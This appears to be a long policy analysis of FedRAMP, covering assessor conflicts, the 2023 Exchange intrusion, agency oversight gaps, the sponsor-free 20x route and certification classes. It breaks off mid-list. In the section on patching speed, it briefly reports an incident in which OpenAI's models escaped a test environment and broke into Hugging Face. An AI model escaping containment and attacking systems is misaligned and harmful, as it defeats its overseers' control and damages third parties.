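According to a former reviewer, two of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos still officially recommended GCC High. It denies that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and says its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration. Coalfire did not answer the reporters' questions. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder. It put Kratos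 on a corrective action plan, which can lead to an assessor losing its recognition. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

If the reviewer's account is right, an agency that reused the package would have seen the recommendation but not the doubts. Reuse depends on a candid official record. GSA told the reporters that a company paying its own assessor creates no inherent conflict if the assessor meets professional ethical duties, and that assessors should report such problems in a formal finding.

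An assessor's temptation to be lenient depends on whether anyone checks its work. Suppose an assessor expects $750,000 in future fees from a client, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points. Candor then costs the assessor $150,000 on average. If losing FedRAMP's recognition would cost it $20 million in business, leniency loses money on average when it brings more than a 0.75% chance of that penalty. The threat can therefore work even if FedRAMP rarely uses it, but only if FedRAMP reads packages closely enough to notice a weak assessment. Bergin, by contrast, argued that since FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should accept their answers.

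The upfront fee that FedRAMP's advisory committee proposed for a central review would also weaken the link, since the provider would no longer be the reviewer's client. It would not stop a provider from deceiving the reviewer. Federal prosecutors have charged a former Accenture employee with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and telling colleagues to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

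### An approved service that hackers broke into

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the Microsoft Exchange Online email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. According to Dudley and Burke, the stolen government mail came from GCC, which FedRAMP had already authorized.

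The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the attack worked. When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, or digital pass, and signs it with a secret key so that other servers will trust it. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open business and government mailboxes as well. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. That year, after an outage, it stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had not finished an automatic system to do so. When the board published its findings, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

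The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security staff had written their own alert, based on a log of who had opened which mailbox. They could see that log only because the department paid for a premium license, so an agency on a cheaper plan would not have had this warning.

The board, a group of government and industry experts that the Department of Homeland Security had set up to study major incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, recorded many of its tokens in a database when it issued them, so it could detect a token it had never issued. The board wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to add such protections to its catalog, from which FedRAMP takes its requirements. It also wanted FedRAMP to be able to reopen the review of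 an approved service after a serious incident.

These recommendations suggest that a provider could meet the common requirements without the defenses that would have stopped this attack. The requirements still set a minimum, which probably matters most for vendors that would otherwise do very little, but in this area it was below what the best providers already did. In addition, the stolen key belonged to Microsoft's consumer login system, which was probably outside the government service that the assessors examined.

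One intrusion, however serious, does not show that approval fails to prevent breaches, because spies have good reason to attack the services that hold officials' email. Researchers would have to compare approved services with similar unapproved ones to measure the effect of approval. GAO's audits, the board's review and ProPublica's investigation do not make this comparison.

Comparing breach rates between approved and unapproved services would be difficult even with good data. Suppose 1% of unapproved services suffer a serious breach each year and approval halves that rate. With 300 services in each group, five years would produce about 15 breaches among the unapproved services and seven or eight among the approved ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The groups would also differ in other ways, because careful vendors may be more likely to apply and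 federal data attracts more skilled hackers.

### Warnings and incident reports

A common program has a clear advantage when a new threat appears, because one office can contact every provider. In February 2026 the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered agencies to address vulnerabilities in Cisco networking equipment. FedRAMP sent one message to all the providers on the Marketplace to collect the information agencies needed, which spared agencies and providers "massive duplicative work", according to FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026).

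Five months earlier, in September 2025, FedRAMP had emailed providers' security contacts about another CISA directive and discovered a "systemic problem". Many approved providers had let their contact details lapse or required people to register on a customer portal before sending a message. FedRAMP then made a working security inbox a condition of approval and began testing the inboxes every quarter.

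The first test, in March 2026, went to 635 services. FedRAMP had announced it about three weeks ahead, but only 80% responded, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026). The response rate was 88% for services at the High impact level and 77% for the 446 at Moderate, so about 100 Moderate services did not reply. FedRAMP also used the form to ask about its rule that providers publish guidance on secure settings. Of the services that replied, 91% said they already complied, which is about 73% of all those tested, but FedRAMP relied on the providers' own reports for this.

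By July a provider that failed the test could lose its certification, and FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services, or 99%, had responded. FedRAMP publicly named the ten that had not and gave them until August 4 to submit a plan or face revocation. The ten included products from Accenture Federal Services and CGI Federal, both large contractors. FedRAMP is evidently willing to threaten established companies, at least over a rule that takes almost no effort to follow.

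The 99% figure is an improvement, but it overstates how quickly an urgent warning would arrive. Providers had a week to answer, and FedRAMP sent up to four reminders, some to sales contacts. It also searched its records for other addresses and asked agencies to help find companies that still hadn't answered. It has not published response times.

Information flows less well from providers to FedRAMP. Under FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures*, providers must report an incident within an hour of identifying it. The older rule covered any suspected incident that might affect the service, so hundreds of services should have produced a steady stream of reports. But most approved providers "rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident", according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, an April 2026 proposal to replace the rule. FedRAMP blamed broad, unclear wording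 and admitted that it had not enforced the rule consistently, so even FedRAMP could not have counted the breaches among the services it had approved.

### Agencies that skip their part

Reviews protect only the agencies that use approved services and keep monitoring them. Nine agencies told OMB they were using unapproved services in early fiscal year 2023, including Energy, Health and Human Services, NASA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and GSA, which runs FedRAMP.

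The true number was probably higher. Fourteen other agencies told OMB they used only approved services. Veterans Affairs and Treasury must have been among them, but both told GAO they had used unapproved ones. The accounts may differ because of timing, though GAO also found that OMB had not made sure agencies' reports were complete. The two departments said some of the unapproved services met special needs and others were older than FedRAMP.

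GAO's *Cybersecurity* (June 2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies. Auditors asked for proof that the agency monitored the system, had procedures for handling incidents, and had a service agreement with measurable and enforceable performance targets. The table gives the number of systems, out of two, for which each agency fully met each test.

| Agency | Monitoring | Incident procedures | Service agreement |
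|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Veterans Affairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small Business Administration | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The State Department could not show that it reviewed the monitoring reports from one of its providers. Veterans Affairs reviewed such reports for both systems but had no evidence that it collected or checked the audit logs, though its own policy requires it. Logs of this kind revealed the 2023 email intrusion. The Small Business Administration had not put its monitoring plan into effect for one system, and that system's security plan was unsigned.

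GAO chose too few systems to generalize from, and agencies may have done work they didn't document. Officials at State and Veterans Affairs said they did monitor their systems. But GAO had found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023. In its cover report on GCC High, FedRAMP told agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. An agency that cannot show it reads its monthly reports is unlikely to have done either.

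### Whether faster approval lowered assurance

FedRAMP's final review has become much faster since late 2024, probably partly because the program cut unnecessary work and partly because it checks less. Dudley and Burke report that few people are left at FedRAMP to verify providers' claims. The reviewers who doubted GCC High worked at that final stage, after an assessor and a department had already passed it.

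The old process did not guarantee security either, since it ended by approving GCC High. Its slow review produced a list of known problems but not the missing diagrams.

The newer 20x route changes the evidence that providers submit. Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, describes its first pilot, in which he led submissions for several companies or products. He had earlier worked for a vendor of compliance software, so he is well informed but not neutral. The old route required a security plan that often ran to 800 pages or more. The pilot replaced it with 51 checks of what a service does, such as whether it limits network traffic, and encouraged providers to automate them. One or two engineers could do the work with the help of AI tools and earlier audits, and Teuscher found the process faster and cheaper.

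Automated checks have a security advantage over a written plan because they can detect a setting that changed last night, while the plan describes the system as its author understood it on one day. They would do less to reveal the problems that worried the GCC High reviewers, which were how data moved through a complicated system and who had access to it. This matters less for the products in the pilot, which were simpler and built for the cloud from the start. The pilot also left out controls on physical security and equipment maintenance because the company hosting the product handles them, which is reasonable if someone has reviewed that company thoroughly.

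Teuscher did not measure security. He did not count the faults that each method found or compare breaches afterwards, and he could hardly have done so a few months into a pilot. FedRAMP has labeled pilot certifications separately on the Marketplace since October 2026, so agencies can at least tell them from full ones. A better test would put a random sample of recently approved services through the full older review and count the serious faults that the faster process missed.

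FedRAMP has become stricter about how quickly providers fix known vulnerabilities. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports a July speech in which Waterman said that companies that cannot fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies. His example was an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. His own team had also found problems with the timely fixing of vulnerabilities in GCC High before FedRAMP approved it.

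## Ending the need for an agency sponsor

A faster final review does not help a company that no agency will sponsor. In *RFC-0023 Rev5 Program Certifications (No Sponsor Required)*, a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP wrote that finding a sponsor had been the biggest challenge for providers for many years. Since August 2026, most new applicants have not needed one.

### Why agencies rarely sponsored newcomers

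The sponsoring agency paid for a review that other agencies could use at little cost, and its official was accountable for the decision. FedRAMP estimated that a first authorization might cost the government hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that monitoring might cost tens of thousands more.

Suppose a product would be worth $100,000 to each of ten agencies, and the review would cost the sponsor $380,000, GAO's average for Veterans Affairs. Together the agencies would gain $1 million, so the review is worth doing. But no single agency would gain enough to pay for it, and each would do better to wait for another to sponsor the product. Agencies would sponsor only products that one of them valued at more than the cost of the review.

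Some agencies left sponsorship to others. In July 2024 the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, complained that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used, according to FedRAMP. Agencies also preferred to sponsor products they already relied on, so a vendor with no federal customers was the least likely to find a sponsor.

Sponsorship also had advantages. It spread the cost of reviews across many agencies' budgets and kept reviewers from spending months on a product no agency wanted.

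### The board closes and a backlog builds

By October 2024, the Joint Authorization Board (JAB), the only route to authorization without an agency sponsor, had been closed for nearly a year. FedRAMP had to build a replacement from scratch just as it used up the pandemic relief money that had supplemented its budget.

Some providers had already paid to prepare for the board's review. That September, Representative Nancy Mace complained that the government had closed one route before opening another, leaving these companies "in limbo". FedRAMP later wrote that it had faced outside pressure to devote all its resources to the few providers the board had abandoned.

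Meanwhile nearly 90 services that did have sponsors were waiting for FedRAMP's final review. The program had planned to finish only 50 reviews in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. In December 2024 it made clearing the backlog its top priority and moved nearly all its staff to that work, which it finished by the end of the fiscal year.

Another reason, besides more staff time, was that the FedRAMP Board, which had replaced the JAB, let reviewers check whether a package gave agencies enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate the risk themselves. FedRAMP did not publish a list of the checks it dropped. Presumably a reviewer could now pass a service with a known weakness if the package disclosed it, as FedRAMP did with Microsoft's GCC High that December.

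Only 77 new services entered the sponsored process that year, while 131 left it with an approval. By January 2026 the final queue had held fewer than ten services for months, and FedRAMP said it could review more Rev5 packages than agencies were sending. The program was now short of sponsors, partly because agencies had lost staff and money for security work in 2025.

### Applying without a sponsor

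Under 20x, FedRAMP reviews the provider's evidence and issues the certificate itself. Each agency must still sign its own ATO, but no agency has to do so before FedRAMP issues the certificate. The 2026 rules combine the two types of certification with the four classes. The table follows FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* and its *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

| Class | 20x | Rev5 |
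|---|---|---|
| A | No sponsor, open since August 3, 2026 | Not offered |
| B | No sponsor, open since August 31, 2026 | Sponsor required, with two temporary exceptions |
| C | No sponsor, open since August 31, 2026 | Sponsor required, with two temporary exceptions |
| D | Planned for 2027 | Sponsor required |

An ordinary software company that missed the first 20x pilot had no sponsor-free route for about a year. That pilot, at the Low level, was open to any cloud-native software provider, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 (Archive)*, but it stopped taking submissions in August 2025. The next pilot, at the Moderate level, admitted only companies that had passed the first one, AI services on a priority list, and tools that help with compliance (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP had meant to open 20x to everyone by March 2026. The government shutdown of late 2025 delayed its plans by about three months,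 according to FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025), and Classes B and C opened five months after the target.

The temporary Rev5 exceptions are for companies that had already spent money on the older process. One covers providers that lost a sponsor, and the other covers providers that held the "FedRAMP Ready" label or had completed the assessment for it. Either way, this must have happened between January 2025 and March 2026. A company that gave up earlier because it could not find a sponsor doesn't qualify.

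These certificates may not last long. Applications close on June 11, 2027, along with all other new Rev5 applications. FedRAMP (2026) announced on December 1, 2026, that it would start closing out existing Rev5 certifications. The exceptions make sense for a company that has paid for most of the work and has an agency waiting, but a company starting now would pay for a certificate it would soon have to replace.

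So far, the 20x route has served only products that run on infrastructure FedRAMP has already certified, according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a September 2026 proposal. A start-up that sells an application can rent such infrastructure, most likely from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but a company that runs its own data centers and wants to compete with those three still needs a sponsor.

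FedRAMP plans to include such companies in its 2027 rules. To prepare, it proposed meetings with providers that run their own infrastructure, hold a Rev5 certificate at Class C or D, and have at least 15 recorded agency uses. Everyone else could comment on the published drafts. FedRAMP has good reason to consult companies that know the subject, but new infrastructure companies will have to meet rules that their established rivals helped shape in meetings.

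### The most sensitive data still needs a sponsor

Under Rev5, FedRAMP will not itself review high-impact services (now Class D), because one such review takes as much effort as three to five reviews at lower levels. It suggests that a provider without a sponsor get a Class C certificate and attach evidence of its extra safeguards for agencies to consider.

A 20x version of Class D would also remove the need for a sponsor. FedRAMP outlined a pilot in September 2026 and published detailed requirements for comment on October 15. It wants at least three agencies to sign ATOs based on the pilot packages during the pilot. But it proposed to admit at most ten services, and each would need a full 20x certificate at Class C before December 1. By early November, one company had that certificate.

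After the pilot, a provider would have to hold a Class C certificate for six months without any corrective action before it could get Class D. It would also have to run on infrastructure certified at Class D. FedRAMP expects few commercial services to make the full investment. A newcomer would no longer need an agency to sponsor it, but it would need enough money to get through two certifications in a row.

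FedRAMP has already postponed the pilot to January 2027 and expects this phase to last until at least June, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026). Sponsored applications also end in June. If 20x Class D is not open to everyone by then, new high-impact services will have no route to authorization, much like the applicants stranded when the JAB closed.

### Who has gotten through

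According to Will, seven products held Class A certificates under 20x by November 3, 2026, and Perplexity held the only full Class C certificate. Another 12 products held pilot certificates at Class B, and about 14 held them at Class C. Nearly 100 products were under way, including some from Anthropic and the network equipment maker Cisco.

These numbers are small next to the more than 500 services certified under Rev5, but the full pipelines had been open for only two to three months. The pilots are better evidence of how hard 20x is. FedRAMP's *Timeline* lists 12 initial approvals from 26 submissions at the Low level and eight from 14 at Moderate, with more following later. So a provider that applied without a sponsor had roughly an even chance of being in the first group approved.

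FedRAMP does not publish company sizes, so the table sorts the publicly named holders only roughly, based on what is generally known about them.

| Size | Holders and what they sell |
|---|---|
| Very large | Google (AI assistant), OpenAI (AI assistant) |
| Mid-sized or heavily funded | Perplexity (AI search), Flock Safety (license plate cameras), Filevine (legal software), Confluent (data streaming), Vanta (compliance software) |
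| Small | Infusion Points (security services), Meridian Knowledge Solutions (training software), Paramify (compliance software), Secureframe (compliance software) |

Press coverage tends to name the famous companies, so the best evidence comes from the two groups FedRAMP announced in full. FedRAMP (2025) reported in July that the first four Low approvals went to Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian and Vanta. Executive Gov reported that the first three places in the Moderate pilot went to Confluent, Meridian and Paramify. Three of these six companies are small, so small specialists can evidently get through, at least when they don't need a sponsor.

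These early holders are not typical, however. Four of the 11 companies in the table sell compliance or security services, so they already had the skills and could advertise the result. Secureframe presented its Moderate approval as proof that its product works. The rules of the second pilot also favored such companies. Not every holder is new to the government, since FedRAMP found that 20x also appealed to providers with Rev5 approval. A better test will be how many of the nearly 100 products under way come from small companies with no earlier approval and no compliance product to sell.

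It is also unclear how much agencies use these services. FedRAMP says agencies use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this on the Marketplace.

### The priority lane for AI services

In August 2025, as the first pilot closed to other companies, FedRAMP began to give priority to AI assistants that federal employees could use every day. FedRAMP (2025) set these criteria:

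- features that large organizations expect, such as single sign-on and control over each employee's access;
- a guarantee that what a model learned from a customer's data would not leave the customer's environment without permission;
- demand from at least five of the government's largest agencies, or a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers;
- availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing set of contracts that agencies can buy from;
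- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

Services that qualified got extra help before and after their review, and could submit at any time. FedRAMP added OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to the list on September 2. No other addition appears in its log of website changes, though the log may be incomplete.

Most of these criteria are reasonable for a product that hundreds of thousands of employees might use, but the demand requirement favors well-known firms. A company could show demand from five large agencies only if their officials already knew its product, and by 2025 most officials had heard of ChatGPT. A start-up with a better assistant and no federal contacts would have needed the council's recommendation instead, and the council was also looking for products that agencies already wanted. The federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, promised attention to products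 "in high demand", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025).

The JAB had a similar rule, which required the equivalent of six customers. But the AI lane also helped a newcomer to FedRAMP. It let OpenAI compete for agencies' business with Google and Microsoft, which had held approvals for years. The lane favored famous companies over obscure ones, an advantage that most start-ups lack.

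### Paying before a buyer has committed

The agency that sponsored a vendor was also a likely customer, so the vendor had some assurance of revenue before it paid for the full assessment. A vendor that certifies without a sponsor may pay before any agency has promised to buy.

With the earlier illustrative numbers, including an upfront cost of $2 million, a vendor whose sponsor is 80% likely to buy needs a contract worth about $1.43 million a year to break even. A vendor with no sponsor and a 30% chance of winning a contract needs $2.62 million a year. The second vendor would break even at the same contract size as the first only if its upfront cost fell to $0.75 million, in proportion to its lower chance of winning.

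The newer process may be that much cheaper, but nobody can check, because FedRAMP dropped its plan to collect data on assessment fees. The comparison also makes sponsorship look better than it was, since many vendors never found a sponsor. For them, the newer process is an improvement even though it is an expensive gamble, because the alternative was no federal sales.

Well-known companies face much less of this risk. OpenAI had to show demand from several agencies to get on the priority list. Perplexity announced that its certificate would let GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its product, so it apparently expected both to be customers.

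Veterans Affairs takes a different approach, reviewing vendors after they win. Edwards reports that under the department's memo of July 28, 2026, requests for information, proposals or quotations should not state or imply that a vendor must already be certified. Zack Schwartz, the technology official who signed it, wanted to avoid unnecessary delays in buying critical systems. The need for such a memo suggests that some staff had been asking for certificates up front.

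The memo and 20x, the sponsor-free route, work better together than separately. Without 20x, a winner would usually still have needed a sponsor, probably Veterans Affairs itself. With 20x, it can go to FedRAMP directly. If the upfront cost were $0.75 million and the vendor paid it only after winning, an uncertified vendor would need a contract of about $0.93 million a year to break even, whatever its chance of winning. A vendor that was already certified would need $0.71 million, a much smaller advantage than before.

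That advantage may be larger in practice, because the department has to wait for an uncertified winner to finish the review and risks the winner failing it. The memo also covers only one department.

### FedRAMP's own capacity

When agencies sponsored services, they did much of the government's work and paid for it. FedRAMP now does that work for every 20x applicant, on a smaller budget. FedRAMP says its budget peaked at $25 million in fiscal year 2024; it was $10 million in early 2026. The program lost about 50 people in fiscal year 2025 and had 28 employees in September 2025, up from 20 in July. Its director, Pete Waterman, hoped to reach 43 and expected hiring to be one of the biggest problems.

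In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) reported that alumni of the U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, made up a significant part of its federal staff. The program's leadership was also unsettled. Six days before applications for Classes B and C opened, Robles (2026) reported in *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles* that GSA was bringing the director back.

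In March 2026, FedRAMP said it was "simply not capable" of taking over traditional Rev5 reviews for everyone without several years of extra funding (FedRAMP, 2026). In January it had estimated that it could handle 40 to 50 sponsor-free Rev5 approvals that year, and only for providers adopting newer rules that make the review easier.

If FedRAMP certified 100 products a year and spent its whole $10 million budget on them, it would have $100,000 for each and nothing left to monitor services it had already approved. If each review took the 480 hours its staff spent on GCC High before 2024, 100 reviews would take 24 people a full year. Most 20x products are much simpler than GCC High, and automated evidence should be quicker to check. But FedRAMP wants the Marketplace to grow to many thousands of services. At 1,000 new certificates a year, the same budget would provide $10,000 for each.

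If the reviews need more than that, FedRAMP will have to ask Congress for money, check less, or let a queue form. With a queue, it would again have to decide who goes first. FedRAMP has already given AI assistants priority and plans to do the same for tools that agencies use to process security data. Charging applicants a fee would let capacity grow with demand, but it would raise the upfront cost for companies that have no customers yet.

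## Lower tiers and accepting other certificates

FedRAMP could reduce the work for its small staff and save vendors money by requiring less of low-risk services or by accepting checks that others have already done. It has tried both, with limited results so far.

A tiered scheme matches the burden of review to the harm that a failure could cause. Reviewers should spend more time on a police database, where a leak could get an informant killed, than on a scheduling tool that holds only login names, where a leak would embarrass an agency. Tiers should also suit small firms, because a start-up can begin with a simple product and a cheap review, then move up once it has customers.

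### What each tier asks for

When GAO counted agencies' authorizations in April 2023, a Low service had to meet 125 controls, a Moderate service 325 and a High service 421. The next month FedRAMP adopted an updated list, which changed the counts to 156, 323 and 410. The Low list grew by a quarter and the other two shrank slightly, so the Low list went from 38% as long as the Moderate list to 48%.

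FedRAMP (2026) currently lists 155 Rev5 controls for Class B, which replaced Low. Eighteen require a written policy and procedures, one for each subject area from access control to supply chains. Ten concern buildings, including emergency lighting and protection from water damage. A start-up that rents its servers can leave most of those ten to its host, but it must write its own policies.

FedRAMP also had a lighter version of Low called LI-SaaS. GAO describes it as a more efficient path for low-impact applications that met certain conditions, such as not storing personal information. The provider could vouch for many of the controls itself, so the assessor had less to test.

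| Tier | Authorizations in use at 24 major agencies, April 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low, lighter version for software | 91 | 6.2% |
| Low, full list | 11 | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 1,120 | 75.8% |
| High | 256 | 17.3% |

Agencies used the lighter version about eight times as often as the full Low list, which suggests that vendors responded to a large saving but not to a modest one. Still, Moderate had 11 times as many authorizations as the two low tiers together. These are counts of agencies' decisions, so a few popular tools could account for many of the 91.

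### Why agencies made little use of the cheap tier

Much federal data is about people, and a service that holds personnel files or home addresses needs at least a Moderate approval. Vendors therefore have good reason to skip the Low tier, since a Moderate approval also covers low-risk uses and a vendor with a Low approval would have to apply again to serve most of the market.

Low-risk products also tend to bring in too little money to cover the cost of authorization. FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks*, a January 2026 proposal, gives the example of an agency that buys 500 licenses at $10 a month each, or $60,000 a year. At the 70% gross margin of the earlier break-even model, the vendor keeps $42,000. By Elevate's estimate of yearly expenses at the Low level, the vendor would need three to five such customers to cover upkeep, before recovering any of the upfront cost. Agencies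 have a similar problem, and FedRAMP says it never makes sense to spend tens of thousands of dollars reviewing a service that only part of an agency will use.

FedRAMP has acknowledged that agencies also ran their own pilot authorizations without following its process, so the 6.9% share understates how much low-risk software they used.

GAO did not ask agencies or vendors why the low tiers were so small, so it is unclear which explanation matters most. A much lighter entry tier could bring in many small firms if the main reason is cost, but it would bring in few if the main reason is the kind of data agencies hold, because the customers those firms want would still need Moderate.

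### Classes A to D

On May 4, 2026, FedRAMP replaced the old levels with lettered classes. It first proposed numbers but chose letters to avoid confusion with the Defense Department's numbered impact levels, according to Elevate. By FedRAMP's definition, a class reflects how much a provider must document and report, so a Class C service is not necessarily more secure than a Class B one.

| Class | Replaces | Suitable for |
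|---|---|---|
| A | The "FedRAMP Ready" label | Low-risk trials |
| B | Low and its lighter version for software | Data whose loss would do limited damage |
| C | Moderate | Data whose loss would do serious damage |
| D | High | Data whose loss would do severe or catastrophic damage |

In November FedRAMP also announced a pilot for a Class G, for cloud services that government bodies provide to each other.

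Class A is the main attempt to make small sales economical. A provider can apply with a readiness report from the older process or with a SOC 2 Type II audit, a common commercial security review. The certificate is meant to be temporary. According to FedRAMP, a provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class once a federal customer uses the service. Under the rules, agencies should not authorize a Class A service for longer than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher certificate.

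This is close to the staged approval that FedRAMP's advisory committee discussed in 2024. But moving up requires a new application, and the provider must first meet all the requirements of the higher class. FedRAMP recommends adding the safeguards gradually before applying. The provider can keep its earlier work but still needs an independent assessment.

Early demand looks reasonable. In the first month, FedRAMP received nearly 30 requests for listing, the step before an application. Seven products held Class A certificates by early November, but nobody has yet reported how many of them have found a federal customer.

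### Measured results in place of written descriptions

20x replaces Rev5's written descriptions with Key Security Indicators, each of which names a capability the service must have. The provider chooses how to prove it, preferably with an automated test. According to Teuscher, FedRAMP aimed to automate checks for at least 80% of the requirements in the pilot.

The table compares an indicator from the 2025 pilot with the closest older control. The evidence shown is typical of each approach, but providers' methods vary.

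| | Older control: boundary protection | Indicator: limiting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Monitor and control traffic at the system's outer edge and at key points inside it, and keep public-facing parts on separate subnetworks | "Configure ALL information resources to limit inbound and outbound traffic" |
| Typical evidence | A written description and network diagrams, which an assessor compares with a sample of settings | The output of a script that reads the traffic rules of every server and database |
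| What it can miss | A setting that someone changed after the assessment | A rule that exists but lets through traffic it should block |

The match is not exact, because FedRAMP condensed the indicators from the same federal catalog the controls come from and did not map them one to one. Another indicator, on controlling traffic flow inside the system, covers part of the same control.

FedRAMP has also loosened the older controls. Many of them leave a value blank, such as how often a provider must do something, and FedRAMP used to fill it in. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), a rule to do something every 30 days had become a target, even for providers whose commercial product did it daily. Most of the values came from Defense and Homeland Security standards that predated the government's use of commercial clouds. FedRAMP is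 removing nearly all of these values, and each provider will state its own.

This should help companies that never designed their products around government practices. It also lets a careless vendor choose a weak value. The safeguard is a reviewer or customer agency that reads the package closely.

How much 20x helps a newcomer depends on the newcomer's engineering. According to Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), two providers seeking the same class can face very different amounts of work if one has automated its security and the other has not. Aprio sells compliance services, but the point is plausible. Long experience with federal paperwork becomes less valuable under 20x, and a young company that manages all its servers through code may be better prepared than a contractor with a large archive of security plans.

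### What the pilots showed

Only about half of the applicants to each 20x pilot were in the first group approved, which understates the pass rate. In the first pilot, FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 packages by the end of September 2025, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, and FedRAMP reported 13 approvals for that fiscal year. Apparently it approved every package it finished reviewing, and the other applicants were still waiting. The government shutdown that began on October 1 then stopped the meetings that reviewers needed.

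FedRAMP limited the first group in the second pilot to three products, which it approved on March 6, 2026. It approved six more by April 27. By November, about 14 products held pilot certificates at Class C, roughly as many as had applied.

A pass rate that high is hard to interpret. Most applicants to the second pilot were well prepared because its rules favored companies with compliance experience. FedRAMP also met with vendors during the pilots and could tell them what was missing. Its accounts don't include the number of faults reviewers found, and without that number nobody can tell whether the applicants were strong or the test was easy.

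FedRAMP found that providers had to involve their engineering teams heavily. The first pilot set few rules about format, so submissions ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". In the second pilot, reviews went faster when providers used consistent machine-readable files and defined what would count as failing a check. Assessors said they did not know how deeply to test.

These problems affect newcomers most. Letting applicants choose their evidence removes needless work, but first-time applicants have to guess what will satisfy the reviewers, while the pilot companies already know. More detailed guidance would help, though it could turn into the kind of templates that 20x was supposed to replace. Providers will also still have to pay an assessor. From January 2027 they must have every indicator independently assessed each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform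 as Class C Certified* (2026).

### Agencies accepting each other's reviews

Reciprocity means that one scheme accepts another's results. Among federal agencies, it rests on the 2022 Act's presumption that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate. Agencies still asked vendors for more, and custom requests are hardest on a company with one compliance employee.

The 2026 rules try to limit such requests. Under FedRAMP (2026), an agency must not demand information or materials beyond what FedRAMP requires unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The same condition applies if an agency wants to insist on Rev5 or 20x. Without that rule, agencies used to the older process could have refused 20x certificates, and the route that needs no sponsor would have been of little use.

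The draft that FedRAMP (2026) published in May barred additional security requirements, but the final text bars only additional information or materials. An agency could argue that it may still ask for an extra safeguard as long as it doesn't ask for extra paperwork. However, a separate rule requires agencies to allow certified services to follow FedRAMP's rules.

The rules set no penalty for agencies that ignore them. Agencies have used unapproved services for years despite a clear OMB mandate, so some will probably keep sending their own questionnaires.

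### State and military schemes

GovRAMP, formerly StateRAMP, runs a similar program for state and local governments and draws on the same federal catalog of controls. It promotes "assess once to serve many", and some states accept its results. According to Elevate's *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, a product with GovRAMP's "Ready" status also qualifies for Level 2 of the Texas cloud program.

FedRAMP does not treat GovRAMP's results the same way. At the end of 2025, GovRAMP was still asking for a fast-track path from its approval to FedRAMP's. Such a path would suit small vendors, who could win a state customer first, then use the income and the review to reach federal agencies. For now, they can reuse much of their documentation but have to go through approval again.

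The two programs may also diverge. GovRAMP planned new materials for 2026 to show how its requirements match Rev5, which FedRAMP is phasing out. It was only exploring how to align with 20x. If the states stay with written controls, a vendor that sells to both state and federal agencies will have to produce two kinds of evidence.

The Defense Department has its own impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. It accepts a FedRAMP Moderate approval for level 2, which covers public and other less sensitive data. From level 4 upward it adds requirements and does its own review. A vendor that wants to handle sensitive military data must therefore pay for this additional approval as well as FedRAMP, and vendors that have already paid face fewer competitors.

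### Accepting commercial audits

Many start-ups have a security audit before they consider selling to the government. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm examines how well a company's security controls worked over a period of months, and business customers often ask for the report. OMB's 2024 memorandum told FedRAMP to set criteria for accepting such outside frameworks, and allowed it to treat some outside certificates as full authorizations where appropriate.

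At an April 2025 meeting, FedRAMP staff reported "strong support" from industry for using existing commercial frameworks, according to MeriTalk. Yet FedRAMP found that no participant in the first 20x pilot was interested in reusing an existing audit. Teuscher, who took part, says his team adapted evidence and tools from earlier audits with great success. Companies probably reused the underlying work but saw little value in submitting an auditor's report that covered different questions.

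The January 2026 proposal would have accepted six kinds of review:

- SOC 2 Type II;
- ISO 27001, an international security standard;
- HITRUST, which is common in health care;
- a GovRAMP approval;
- Level 2 of the Defense Department's certification for contractors;
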